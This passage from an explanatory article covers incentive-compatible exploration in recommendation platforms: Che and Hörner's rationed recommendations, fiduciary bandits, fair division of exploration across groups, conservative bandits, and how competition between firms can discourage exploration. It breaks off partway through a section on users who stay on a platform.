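The platform must decide in advance when to switch to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, users could draw conclusions from the timing. For instance, they might infer that option 2 had not done well, because otherwise the platform would still be testing it, and then refuse it.

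The difficulty that incentives add therefore lies in collecting the initial results, because those also have to come from users who could refuse. Sellke and Slivkins designed an algorithm in which each result makes the platform's later advice more credible, so the platform can raise the probability of exploring exponentially over time. Even so, the process can take very long. The time required typically grows only moderately with the number of options but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, so people who are nearly certain that the new restaurant is mediocre and the old one good are extremely hard to persuade.

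Exploration is easier in the common case of one well-known option and one new one. For a standard family of priors, Sellke and Slivkins showed that with two options the required time depends mainly on the belief that users hold less firmly. Near-certainty about the old restaurant is therefore not a major obstacle if users are open-minded about the new one. With three or more options, two firmly held beliefs are enough to make the delay exponential again.

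The delay also depends on how the options are related. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) shows that initial exploration no longer takes exponentially long when the options fill a ball in the space of their features, so that an option exists in every direction.

Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could also get its initial results by charging restaurants an entry fee and using the money to subsidise their first trials. For some common priors, the number of trials needed per restaurant grows only with the logarithm of the number of restaurants, so the fee could stay low even on a large platform.

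### Rationed "spam" for new products

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, studied a platform that promotes a single new product, such as a film. The film is good with probability p₀ and worth 1 to a viewer if good and 0 if bad. Each viewer gives up c in time or money to watch it. If c is greater than p₀, nobody will watch without a recommendation. If the platform gets conclusive news that the film is good, from its own research or from viewers, it recommends the film to everyone. Che and Hörner call a recommendation without such news "spam", and ask how much of it users will tolerate.

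Suppose p₀ is 0.4 and c is 0.5, and the platform's own research identifies a good film 10% of the time. The platform then has good news with probability 0.04. With probability 0.96 it has none, and it recommends the film to one user in six anyway. Each user therefore receives a genuine recommendation with probability 0.04 and spam with probability 0.16. The film is good in all the genuine cases and in 0.06 of the 0.16, so half of all recommendations are for a good film, which is just enough to justify the cost of 0.5. If the platform sent spam to more than one user in six, users would ignore even the genuine recommendations.

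In the full model, users arrive continuously and the limit changes over time. If p is the platform's current estimate that the film is good, given that no news has arrived, the largest share of users to whom it can send spam is

$$\hat{\alpha}(p) = \frac{(1-c)(p_0 - p)}{(1-p_0)(c - p)},$$

or everyone, if this exceeds 1. On the day of release p equals p₀, so the share is zero. Users know that the platform can't have learned anything yet. As time passes without news, the platform grows more pessimistic, but users don't know whether news has arrived, and it becomes more and more plausible to them that it has. The platform can therefore send more spam until its own estimate falls so low that further exploration isn't worth the cost. In one case that Che and Hörner plot, with p₀ at 1/2 and c at 2/3, the share rises from zero to about 31% and then drops to nothing when the estimate reaches 0.35.

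A platform that could force people to watch would instead show the film to everyone from the first day and then stop. Total exploration is the same in both cases, but a platform that has to persuade people spreads it over a longer period, so good films take longer to reach their audience.

Besides supplying information, the platform's own research can make spam possible. With neither research nor fans who would watch for free, p never falls below p₀ and the platform can never send spam. Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, which hired musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. In their model, such research is most useful in the first days after release, when the platform has little credibility from other sources.

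Several changes to the model affect how much the platform can explore:

- If everyone can see past recommendations, as with published ratings, the platform has to start its campaign at a random moment, because users would recognise spam that began on a predictable date. Learning is slower on average.
- If users don't know how long a product has been available and it stays on offer for long enough, the platform can explore as much as if it could give orders. Most users will probably arrive after the exploration is over, when every recommendation is genuine.
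- If some users trust every recommendation, the platform does best to begin by sending spam to everybody. Sceptical users ignore it, and the trusting ones bear the cost of exploration.
- If the platform can't tell how costly a trial is to each user, its room for spam may vanish. Che and Hörner report that when these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can do no better than tell users everything it knows.

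These results assume the platform wants what is best for its users as a whole. Che and Hörner acknowledge that a service paid by advertisers may prefer to recommend too much, although users who see too many bad films will leave.

### Paying users to explore

A platform can also pay people to try uncertain options, which requires no secrecy. Frazier and co-authors analysed this approach in 2014. In the two-option example, if option 1 proved to be worth 0.7 and everyone knew it, a payment of 0.3 would persuade user 2 to try option 2.

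To get as much exploration from user 2 as the hidden scheme does, the platform would have to pay user 2 whenever option 1 was worth between 0.4 and 0.8. The payment would average 0.08 over all cases, which equals user 2's average loss under the hidden scheme compared with the greedy platform. Hiding the result therefore shifts this loss from the platform to user 2.

Payments also get users to explore in cases where advice can't. For example, if option 1 is certain to be worth at least 0.5, a payment averaging 0.35 would get user 2 to try option 2, and the benefits to four later users would cover the payment.

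Platforms rarely pay people to stream films or music, or to give feedback on them. Che and Hörner point out that a platform can't easily check whether someone paid to play a song has listened to it. They mention limited exceptions, such as Amazon's Vine programme, which gives free products to selected reviewers. Payment also affects who takes part. Mansour and colleagues note that discounts attract people who care most about price, and that payment for joining a medical trial appeals more to poorer patients, so the results may not apply to everyone else. Money also doesn't always make up for a bad result, particularly in medicine.

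### What users have to believe

Incentive-compatible advice requires users to know the platform's rule, trust the platform to follow it, and draw the correct statistical conclusions from each recommendation. Che and Hörner argue that a platform can earn this trust by visibly limiting how many titles it recommends. But Slivkins lists ordinary reactions that the theory leaves out, such as dislike of being singled out for an experiment and reluctance to follow advice given without reasons. Slivkins also describes an approach by Immorlica and co-authors that requires less of users. The platform shows each person a selected part of the record, and the analysis only has to assume how people respond to a fixed set of data.

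The platform also needs to know what users believe. If user 2 in the example thought that option 2 had a 35% chance of being worth 1, instead of 40%, they wouldn't follow the advice, because option 1 is worth 0.4 on average when the platform recommends option 2. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 would solve the problem, but user 2 would explore less. Mansour and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs only limited knowledge of the prior and allows users' beliefs to differ to some extent. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) studies how to avoid relying on a particular prior, on the assumption that users are unsure when they arrive.

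### When users have other sources of information

All these schemes work only if the user knows less than the platform. But drivers also listen to traffic reports, and diners talk to friends who have eaten at the restaurant. Chakarov and colleagues examined a version of the two-option example in which each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing all earlier results.

If the platform can tell which users have seen the record, it gives them honest advice and explores with the others. Otherwise, it has to give advice that both kinds of user would follow. An informed user will refuse option 2 whenever option 1 is worth more than 0.4, so the platform can recommend only option 1 and never learns what option 2 is worth. The probability that option 1 is worth more than 0.4 and option 2 is worth 1 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and in those cases option 1 is worth 0.7 on average. The expected loss is therefore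 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 per user forever, and the platform does no better than a greedy one.

The platform can still get users to explore without requiring everyone to follow its messages. It sends the same messages as in the original scheme but repeats each one until a user acts on it. Informed users ignore a message that goes against their interest, but uninformed users follow it. Since half of users are uninformed on average, exploration takes only slightly longer than before. The scheme needs the stricter cut-off of 0.799 because Chakarov and colleagues allow users to break ties however they like.

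The impossibility result applies only to advice that has to suit every user. How much a platform can do depends on how many users lack other information. If only one in 100 did, the platform would have to wait for about 100 users each time it needed someone to follow its advice. If everyone saw the full record, no message could get anyone to try option 2 once option 1 had proved to be worth more than 0.4.

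Repeating messages can also fail when users have no outside information. In another example, users don't know which of two theories is true. Under one, option 1 is worth 0 and option 2 is worth 0.5, and under the other these values are reversed. Option 3 is worth either 0.25 or 0.55, with equal probability, whichever theory is true. A cautious user can reasonably stay with option 3, since either of the others might be worth nothing. If everyone does so and option 3 is worth only 0.25, the platform never finds out which option is worth 0.5. If users instead followed any reasonable recommendation, the platform would find out within two rounds.

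Even a slight reluctance to switch can block exploration. Suppose users ignore differences of less than 0.1. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.45 or 0.525. Users who cared about any difference would start with option 1, because its expected value is slightly higher, and the platform could then guide everyone after them to the better option. But users who ignore small differences may all take option 2 out of habit. The platform then has no results to report for option 1, and nothing it can report about option 2 makes the difference large enough for anyone to switch.

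## What a platform owes the user it is serving now

A user who follows incentive-compatible advice does at least as well, on average, as they would without a platform. But the platform knows more than the user, and it sometimes recommends an option it expects to be worse than the one the user would have chosen alone. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) studied how much a platform can still learn if it owes its users a stronger guarantee. In law, a fiduciary must use all their knowledge in a client's interest.

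### Five standards of loyalty

The model extends the last section's two-option one to any number of options, and a single trial still reveals an option's value. A trial of one option tells the platform nothing about the others. The platform may choose between options by lottery, with probabilities that it sets itself. From strictest to loosest, the possible standards are:

- Delegate: the platform gives each user the option they would choose if they knew everything the platform knows. Only a greedy platform does this.
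- Ex-post individual rationality: the platform may recommend any option that it expects to be at least as good as the default. It can pass over the best-looking option to learn about another one.
- Ex-ante individual rationality: the lottery as a whole must be at least as good as the default. Some users may draw an option that the platform expects to be worse.
- Incentive compatibility alone: following the advice must be in the user's interest given what the user knows.
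- No guarantee: the platform may, for example, try every option once and then keep the best.

If h is the record of past results, X_r the value of option r, p_r its probability in the lottery, and option 1 the default, then the ex-ante standard is

$$\sum_r p_r\,\mathbb{E}[X_r \mid h] \ge \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid h].$$

The ex-post standard requires E[X_r | h] ≥ E[X_1 | h] separately for every option that has a chance of being drawn.

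### Three options worked through

In an example from Bahar and colleagues, option 1 is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, option 2 any from 0 to 20, and option 3 any from 0 to 10. The expected values are 15, 10 and 5. The first user gets option 1, and what the platform may do next depends on the result.

If option 1 is worth more than 10, as it is for 20 of its 31 possible values, no untried option or lottery over untried options can match it. Under the three strictest standards, everyone then gets option 1 forever. If option 1 is worth 5 or less, the ex-post and ex-ante standards both let the platform try the other two. A delegate would try option 2, and then option 3 only if neither option 1 nor option 2 was worth more than 5.

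The lottery matters when option 1 is worth between 6 and 10. Suppose it is worth 8. A delegate gives the second user option 2 and never tries option 3, and a platform bound by the ex-post standard can do no better. Under the ex-ante standard, the platform can give the second user option 3 with probability up to 0.4, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

The order of the trials matters. If the second user draws option 3, the platform can still test option 2 on the third user, since its expected value of 10 is above 8. But if option 2 goes first and proves to be worth 8 or less, nothing is left to balance the low expected value of option 3, and the platform can never try it. The platform should therefore use a promising untried option to balance the test of a less promising one before it learns what the promising option is actually worth.

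This leaves the second user expecting 8 instead of the 10 that a delegate would provide. The third user also loses a little on average, which brings the combined loss to about 2.7. Later users gain only about 0.05 each, so it takes about 55 of them to offset the loss from the lottery.

Averaged over all possible values of option 1, the results once exploration is over are:

| Standard | Expected value per user |
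|---|---|
| Delegate | 17.24 |
| Ex-post individual rationality | 17.26 |
| Ex-ante individual rationality | 17.27 |
| Incentive compatibility alone | 17.53 |
| No guarantee | 17.53 |

Even under the strictest standard, the loss here is less than 2%. Most of it comes from cases where option 1 is worth more than 10, and a lottery can't help in those cases.

As in the two-option example, incentive compatibility does not lower the average result in the long run. It is a different kind of requirement from the others, though, because a platform can meet the ex-ante standard with advice that users would refuse. If the second user were told to take option 3, they would choose option 2 instead, because it is also untried and has twice the expected value. Bahar and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that meets both the ex-ante standard and incentive compatibility. It divides users into blocks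 and runs the lottery for one random member of each block, while the others get the default or the best option found so far. With enough users, its average result approaches the best that the ex-ante standard allows.

Bahar and colleagues summarise their constraint as a ban on recommending anything the platform knows to be worse, in expectation, than what users would get on their own. This describes the ex-post standard better than the ex-ante one. In the example, the lottery is fair to each user before the draw, but the platform makes its recommendation after the draw. If a user draws option 3, the platform recommends an option with an expected value of 5 while knowing that the default is worth 8.

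### What loyalty can cost

The loss can be much larger when the best options are long shots. Suppose the default is certain to be worth 1, and each of nine other options is worth 10 with a probability just under one in ten, and otherwise nothing. Each of the nine has an expected value just below 1, so no lottery over them matches the default and a platform bound by the ex-ante standard never tries any. A platform free to test them all would find a winner about 61% of the time, and its later users would get about 6.5 on average instead of 1. With K options and a highest possible value of H, Bahar and colleagues showed that the ratio can reach at least

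$$H\left(1 - e^{-K/H}\right).$$

Moving from the ex-post to the ex-ante standard can matter almost as much. In another of their examples, the default is usually worth 1 but has a small chance of being worth H. A second option is certain to be worth 2, and the rest are the same long shots. When the default turns out to be worth 1, the ex-post standard leaves users with the second option. Under the ex-ante standard, the platform can mix the second option with the long shots until it has tested every long shot.

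These are worst cases. If every option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to the same maximum, and the default is only very slightly better than the rest, the ex-ante standard loses at most an eighth of the achievable value. Exploration stops in about half the cases, but only because the default has turned out to be good. New songs and videos are probably more like the long shots, since most do poorly and a few do extremely well.

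In the last section's two-option example, the ex-ante standard permits no more exploration than the greedy algorithm, because there is no third option to balance the risk. Each later user therefore gets 0.072 less than under the incentive-compatible scheme.

### The case for loyalty

When an adviser recommends something, people normally assume the adviser thinks it is good for them. A driver who asks for the quickest way home doesn't get the advice they asked for if the app sends them down a road it estimates to be slower, to collect data that will help tomorrow's drivers. Bahar and colleagues argue that users could see such recommendations as a betrayal of trust. The theory of incentive compatibility partly answers this objection, because it assumes that users know the platform's rule and shows when they still do best by following it. But a person can accept that a rule is good for them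 on average and still object when the adviser knowingly gives them the worse option.

Under an incentive-compatible scheme, users can consent to the policy as a whole but not to a particular trial. The platform can publish its rule, but the scheme works only if users don't know that they are in a trial.

In practice, firms ask for much less than informed agreement to a policy. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a learning system that a social network used against abusive accounts. The experiment's reviewers decided that the terms of service were transparent enough, partly because a special consent process could have changed users' behaviour and produced an unrepresentative sample. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) reports that American research rules also let researchers do without informed consent when the risk is extremely low and consent is difficult to get, although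 22% of the researchers in one survey thought consent was always necessary. These reasons are adequate for testing a slightly duller video, but not for a trial that could do someone serious harm.

Continued use is also weak evidence of consent if people can't easily leave. Bird and colleagues considered the ethical questions urgent because autonomous systems were beginning to experiment on infrastructure that large populations depend on. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* gives the example of biometric and payment systems tested in refugee camps, where people have very little power to refuse. It contrasts the lack of institutional checks on social media and generative AI with the safeguards medicine adopted after the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study.

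### The case for exploration

A user who objects to being experimented on usually benefits from experiments on other people. The platform can recommend a good restaurant because earlier diners tried it before anyone knew whether it was good. Even a platform that always recommends the best-looking option depends on such trials, so a user who demands that option every time is asking to benefit from other people's risks without taking any.

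A user who didn't know their place in the queue would choose exploration. With 1,000 users in the two-option example, the incentive-compatible scheme leaves only two of them worse off than a greedy platform would. Someone equally likely to be any of the 1,000 would gain about 0.0717 on average.

Bahar and colleagues proved a version of this. If users arrive in random order, don't know their place in it, and there are enough of them, they will follow a platform's recommendations even if it simply tests every option in turn and then sticks with the best. As in Che and Hörner's model, this works because most users arrive after the exploration is over. The proof assumes that any option could turn out worse than the expected value of any other.

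The argument is weaker when the early users are always the same people. A navigation app must relearn traffic each morning, so drivers who leave at dawn may do the testing every day. If the two-option example were repeated daily with new options, a driver who was always second would get 0.5 a day, the same as without the app, while people who left later got 0.7. That driver would know that they will never be one of the later drivers who benefit. The platform can restore the argument by choosing its testers at random, as Bahar and colleagues' algorithm does within each block.

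Users who visit only once benefit from earlier trials as much as anyone, and they too might have arrived at any point in the queue. But while someone who makes a thousand visits at random times will get close to the average result, a one-time visitor who happens to be a tester has no later visits to offset the loss. This is acceptable if the loss is one dull video, but much less so if it is the only night of a holiday.

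In medicine, the losses may be permanent. Bastani and colleagues note that it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment except the one that looks best for them, and Bahar and colleagues say that relaxing the delegate standard may be impossible in fields such as healthcare and banking. But higher stakes increase the benefit of exploration to later users as well as the loss to the present one. A treatment with a success rate 5 percentage points lower than another fails in one more patient out of every 20, whether those patients are in a trial or among the thousands who would get it for years if the trial were never run.

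High stakes are therefore a stronger reason to ask patients than to refuse to explore. Even if a patient would have agreed to a trial without knowing how early they would be treated, researchers should still ask, because the patient knows that they are ill now and may never benefit from the results. Asking is also worth the trouble when so much depends on the choice, which is seldom true of a choice between videos.

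### Dividing the burden between groups

Even if exploration is justified overall, some people may do much more of it than others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) showed that a lone learner's total regret must keep growing, while someone who watches another person explore can keep theirs below a fixed limit, however long they continue.

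A free rider only needs to see how often a sensible explorer chooses each option, not how those choices turned out, because the explorer eventually chooses the best option most of the time. A diner, for example, could copy the regulars without reading any reviews. This works only if everyone has the same tastes. Jung and colleagues found that when tastes differ, a free rider needs to know both the other diners' preferences and their results, and must have preferences that resemble some combination of theirs.

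A platform can also unintentionally place more of the burden of exploration on one group. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example with two groups of equal size and three options. Group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. The average reward is 0 for option 1, 0.5 for option 2 and 0.7 for option 3. The platform has to test option 1 to learn that it is bad for everyone. Each test reduces the average reward by 0.5 for a member of group A and by 0.7 for a member of group B, so the platform minimizes total regret by testing only on group A.

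A UCB algorithm does this automatically. Option 1's optimistic score rises slowly while nobody is trying it. When the score passes 0.5, the next member of group A gets option 1, does badly, and brings the score down again. The score hardly ever reaches 0.7, so group B almost never has to try option 1. Baek and Farias proved that in this kind of problem, under any algorithm that minimizes total regret in the long run, the group whose best option is poorest gains nothing from sharing data with the others.

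Their alternative uses a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. It compares each group's regret with what that group would have suffered if it had learned alone, and chooses the division that maximizes

$$\sum_g \log(\text{reduction in regret for group } g).$$

Because of the logarithm, a given improvement counts for more if it goes to a group that has gained little, and a division that leaves any group with no gain is the worst possible. In the example, the formula assigns about a quarter of the tests to group B. The long-run regrets, as multiples of the logarithm of the number of users, are:

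| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups learn separately | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash's solution | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Fairness raises total regret by about 10% in the long run. When Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 users, the increase was 4.7%.

They also applied the method to the records of 5,700 patients on the blood thinner warfarin, divided into three racial groups. Minimizing total regret left one group with 71.1 of the total 78.6 units, only slightly less than the 78.6 it would have had alone. Nash's solution reduced that group's regret to 54.0 and raised another's from 5.6 to 25.4, while the total rose by only about 1%. These figures come from long-run formulas rather than a trial, but they suggest that a platform can sometimes correct a very unequal division without adding much to total regret. In one set of simulated problems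 deliberately built to be lopsided, however, fair division typically lost between a third and a half of the benefit of sharing data.

### When other people's data make things worse

In all these examples, sharing data leaves every group at least as well off as learning alone. Raghavan and colleagues constructed a case where sharing leaves some group worse off. Drivers can reach their destination over two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom one, but 5% of the minority can use either.

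When everyone is on the platform, a UCB algorithm quickly learns much more about the top bridge than the bottom one, so it sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge to learn more about it. When only the minority is present, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom bridge is better. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the bridges are too similar for it to tell in time which is better.

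The harm in this example is tiny, however. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so the minority can lose at most about 2.5 units in total. Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological because the difference between the bridges has to shrink as the number of drivers grows. They show that if the difference stays fixed, the majority's presence can only help the minority in the long run. The example proves that more data can hurt some users, but it gives little reason to expect serious harm.

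### Capping the loss

A platform can also put a limit on what exploration may cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to try new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. If the current design earns μ₀ per user on average, and μ_s is the average for the design that user s receives, the requirement is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_s \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

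where α is 0.1. Each user who gets the current design adds αμ₀ to a budget, and the algorithm can spend this budget on exploration. Before it tries the option with the highest UCB score, it checks whether the budget would survive even on a pessimistic estimate of that option's value. If not, it shows the current design.

Suppose the current design succeeds 60% of the time. Each showing adds 0.06 to the budget, and trying a new design, which might never succeed, could use up 0.54. The algorithm can therefore run its first trial on the tenth user. Wu and colleagues showed that this stop-and-start approach adds a limited amount to the regret, whereas building up the whole budget before exploring multiplies the regret, here by roughly 17 if constants are ignored.

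The cap protects the firm's total but not the individual user. The tenth user may get a worthless design because the nine before got good ones. With a million users, the rule would let the platform give 100,000 of them nothing. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) recommends such caps for healthcare and investment, where losses beyond the baseline are intolerable. But a hospital that kept its average within 10% of standard care could still treat some patients very badly.

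The same formula would protect individuals if the platform kept a separate budget for each user. A regular user would then receive the current design nine times before first trying an unknown one, and a one-time visitor would never try one. Regular users would do all the exploration, and they also have the most later visits in which to benefit from it.

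## Why competing firms may choose algorithms that explore too little

So far, a user's only alternative to the platform has been to choose without its help. But most platforms have rivals, and a user who expects a poor result from one can go to another. Exploration can therefore hurt the firm too, because the firm may lose customers and the data they would have supplied.

Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) found in *Competing Bandits* that fierce competition can push firms into using the greedy algorithm, while weaker competition can favour algorithms that explore.

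### Two firms with the same learning problem

In their model, two firms offer the same options, whose average rewards nobody knows at the start. Each firm commits to an algorithm before the first user arrives. Users then arrive one at a time:

1. The user estimates what each firm would give them and picks one.
2. That firm's algorithm picks an option.
3. The user receives a reward of 1 or 0, which only that firm observes, and leaves for good.

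Each firm wants as many users as possible. Neither sets a price, because the model is meant for free services that are funded by advertising and compete mainly on quality.

In the theoretical version, users know both algorithms, their own place in the queue and the prior, but not what happened to earlier users, so they can calculate the expected reward at each firm. The outcome depends on how strictly they act on that calculation.

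### When every user picks the better firm

Suppose first that every user goes to the firm with the higher expected reward and tosses a coin if they are equal. Both firms have the two options from the first section, a familiar one that succeeds 60% of the time and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Firm A is greedy. Firm B would try the new option on its first user and be greedy after that.

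The first user expects a 0.6 chance of success from A and 0.5 from B, and goes to A. The second user knows that B still has no customers and would run its trial on whoever goes there next, so that user also chooses A, as does everyone after. B never runs its trial, although with 1,000 later users the trial would have been worth about 33 successes.

B gains little by delaying its trial. Suppose it copies A for its first nine users and plans to try the new option on its tenth. The first nine users in the queue see no difference between the firms and choose at random. The tenth user in the queue calculates a 1/512 chance that all nine chose B, in which case B's next user will get the new option. This lowers B's expected reward from 0.6 to 0.5998, so the tenth user chooses A. All later users face the same comparison and also choose A.

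Aridor and colleagues proved this in general. Suppose one firm is greedy and the other would first depart from the greedy choice with its nth user. Everyone from the nth user in the queue onwards then goes to the greedy firm, because the departure lowers the expected reward at that point and a firm without users gets no data to recover with. Being greedy is therefore each firm's dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the rival does, and both firms are greedy in the only equilibrium.

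Real users don't react to a difference of 0.0002, so this is a limiting case. It also depends heavily on how users break ties. If they always favour one firm when the two look equal, that firm can win every user without learning anything, by sticking with the option that looked best at the start.

### When a few users choose at random

Now suppose a small share of users pick a firm at random, perhaps because they have never compared the two. Each firm then gets at least a fraction ε₀ of all users, whatever its reputation, and can keep learning.

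Let BIR(n), short for Bayesian instantaneous regret, be the average amount by which a firm's nth user falls short of the best option. Under some technical assumptions, firm 1 wins every user who doesn't choose at random once

$$\mathrm{BIR}_1\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_0 n\right) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{BIR}_2(n)$$

holds for good. Firm 1 must do at least twice as well as firm 2 even if it has learned from only half its guaranteed share of users and firm 2 has learned from everybody.

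If 10% of users choose at random, ε₀ is 0.05. In the example, a greedy rival that never tries the new option has a constant shortfall of 0.08. If firm 1's shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of n, the condition holds after 25,000 users. If the rival instead explores crudely, and its shortfall shrinks as one over the cube root of n, the condition holds after about 4.1 million. Both figures ignore constants, and firm 1 may well pull ahead sooner. But they suggest that, to pull ahead, a firm with a better algorithm needs either a large market or a rival whose shortfall has stopped shrinking.

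A firm that explores well can still lose to a diluted copy of its own algorithm. The copy makes the greedy choice with probability p, throws away the result, and otherwise does what the original would do. When the original first explores, the copy looks slightly better because it explores less often, so it attracts everyone who isn't choosing at random. It then learns from only some of its users, but it has nearly all of them. Aridor and colleagues showed that the copy keeps its lead if

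$$(1-\varepsilon_0)(1-p) > \varepsilon_0.$$

With ε₀ at 0.05, the copy can make the greedy choice for 94% of its users and still learn from 0.95 × 0.06 = 5.7% of the market, while the original has only 5%.

Each firm therefore has an incentive to be slightly greedier than the other. But if both become fully greedy, either can gain by switching to a much better algorithm, so typically no pair of algorithms is stable. Aridor and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by assuming that firms choose from a short list of very different algorithms, one of which is far better than the rest, so both firms choose it. Aridor and colleagues consider this assumption fairly realistic, but in many algorithms a single number sets the amount of exploration, and an engineer can quickly lower it to explore slightly less than a competitor.

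### When users respond gradually

Under the third rule, the chance that a user picks a firm rises smoothly with the firm's lead in quality. A firm that explores loses a few users at a time instead of all of them, so it can survive a temporary disadvantage. It will eventually attract more than half the market if its algorithm is better by only some fixed percentage, even with slightly fewer users to learn from.

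The reward for being better is smaller too. Suppose each percentage point of extra quality raises a firm's market share by half a point. A firm whose users do 8 percentage points better than those of a greedy rival then gets 54% of the market. If both algorithms eventually find the best option, even this lead fades.

### Simulations and the death spiral

The theory assumes that users know each firm's algorithm and can calculate what it will give them. In simulations, Aridor and colleagues instead had users rely on reputation, which is closer to word of mouth. Each firm's reputation score is the average reward of its last 100 users, and every new user picks the firm with the higher score. To provide data for the initial scores, each firm first serves 20, 250 or 500 users who have no choice of firm. Another 2,000 users then choose between the firms.

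The firms have ten options and use one of three algorithms: greedy, epsilon-greedy with 5% exploration, or Thompson sampling. Aridor and colleagues compared the algorithms on three kinds of problem, with 1,000 random draws of each. In the "needle in a haystack" problem, one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other nine 50%. In the "uniform" problem, success rates are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. In the "heavy-tail" problem, very high and very low rates are more common than moderate ones.

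Without a competitor, Thompson sampling does best in the long run and the greedy algorithm worst. When the two compete, Thompson sampling gets these average market shares, with margins of error of two or three points:

| Problem | Warm-up of 20 | Warm-up of 250 | Warm-up of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tail | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Uniform | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Needle in a haystack | 68% | 62% | 65% |

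After a short warm-up, the greedy algorithm wins on two of the three problems. Thompson sampling is still trying poor options when users start to compare scores, and in most runs its reputation is lower at first. A longer warm-up lets it finish most of this exploration before users can leave. In the haystack problem no option is terrible, so exploration barely hurts Thompson sampling's reputation, and it wins from the start.

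Aridor and colleagues call the losing firm's decline a death spiral. A firm that explores looks worse, so it attracts fewer users, learns more slowly and falls further behind. To detect this, they recorded the last time two consecutive users chose different firms, after which every user chose the same firm. In the heavy-tail problem with the short warm-up, this last switch came after an average of only 68 of the 2,000 users, and in at least half the runs one firm served everyone from the beginning.

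The average shares therefore mostly measure how often each firm takes the whole market. In another set of heavy-tail runs, Thompson sampling had an average share of 29% with a variance of 0.20. The variance would have been 0.21 if a single firm had won every user in each run.

Average quality also doesn't reliably predict which algorithm wins. In the haystack problem, for example, the greedy algorithm either finds the best option and does slightly better than Thompson sampling, or misses it and does much worse. A user who only checks which score is higher treats a narrow lead the same as a wide one. An algorithm that is usually slightly ahead but occasionally far behind can therefore beat one that is better on average.

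A few inattentive users can help the better algorithm overtake its competitor, but slowly. When 10% of users chose at random in the heavy-tail problem, Thompson sampling's share against the greedy algorithm was 43% after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. When no users chose at random, its share stayed at about 30% however long the simulation ran.

### What a head start does

Aridor and colleagues then let one firm serve 200 users before the other entered. In the heavy-tail problem, the late entrant's average share was:

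| Entrant's algorithm | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent uses epsilon-greedy | Incumbent is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 8.3% | 17% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.5% | 25% | 23% |
| Greedy | 12% | 36% | 30% |

The incumbent does best with Thompson sampling whatever the entrant does, because it can explore while its users have nowhere else to go. The entrant does best with a greedy algorithm because it has to look good immediately, even though it has the greater need to learn.

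A head start gives a firm both data and an established reputation. To separate their effects, Aridor and colleagues ran one version in which the incumbent kept its early data but the early results didn't count towards its reputation score, and another in which the results counted but the data was erased from its algorithm. Against a greedy entrant, an incumbent using Thompson sampling won 85% of the market with the data alone, 66% with the reputation alone, and 88% with both. For a greedy incumbent, data and reputation were worth about the same, because it had made poorer use of its early users.

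Users did best when one firm had a head start and chose Thompson sampling. Their total regret was then close to what it would have been under a monopolist using that algorithm. Two greedy firms that entered together served users about as well as a greedy monopolist, and adding more greedy firms either made no difference or left users slightly worse off.

However, the monopolist uses a greedy algorithm only by assumption. Aridor and colleagues reason that because its users have no alternative, it would choose the algorithm that is cheapest to run. If it cared about users' results, it would choose the best algorithm, and with everyone's data it could serve them better than two competitors could.

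### The inverted U

Economists have long argued that innovation is weakest when competition is either very weak or very strong, so a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U. The idea goes back to a 1942 book by Joseph Schumpeter. Aridor and colleagues find the same pattern if innovation means adopting a better exploration algorithm.

If all users choose at random, a better algorithm wins no extra customers, so a firm that counts only customers has no reason to use one. If users respond gradually to quality, a better algorithm gains users despite its early mistakes. If all but a few users always choose the firm they expect to be better, an algorithm must be much better than its rival's to win. If every user chooses this way, a firm that explores loses its customers. In the simulations, a firm that will face a rival later has a strong reason to explore now, but one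 that already faces a rival or enters late often doesn't.

In most theories of this kind, firms limit research because it is expensive and competition shrinks the profits that would pay for it. Here a firm might reject a better algorithm even if it were free, because the firm's reputation would suffer before it improved. The curve summarizes only a handful of cases, though. Aridor and colleagues didn't measure competition on a common scale, so a regulator can't use the curve to judge whether a particular market has too much or too little competition.

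### Users who stay and care about later visits

Those users visit once, so all the benefit of exploration goes to other users. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) instead models users who stay on a platform and receive a series of recommendations. Two platforms commit to algorithms, and then each of N users picks a platform. Users care about their total reward, though they may discount later rewards.

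Let R_A(n) be the total that each user expects from algorithm A if n people use the platform and it learns from all of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare what users get with two benchmarks:

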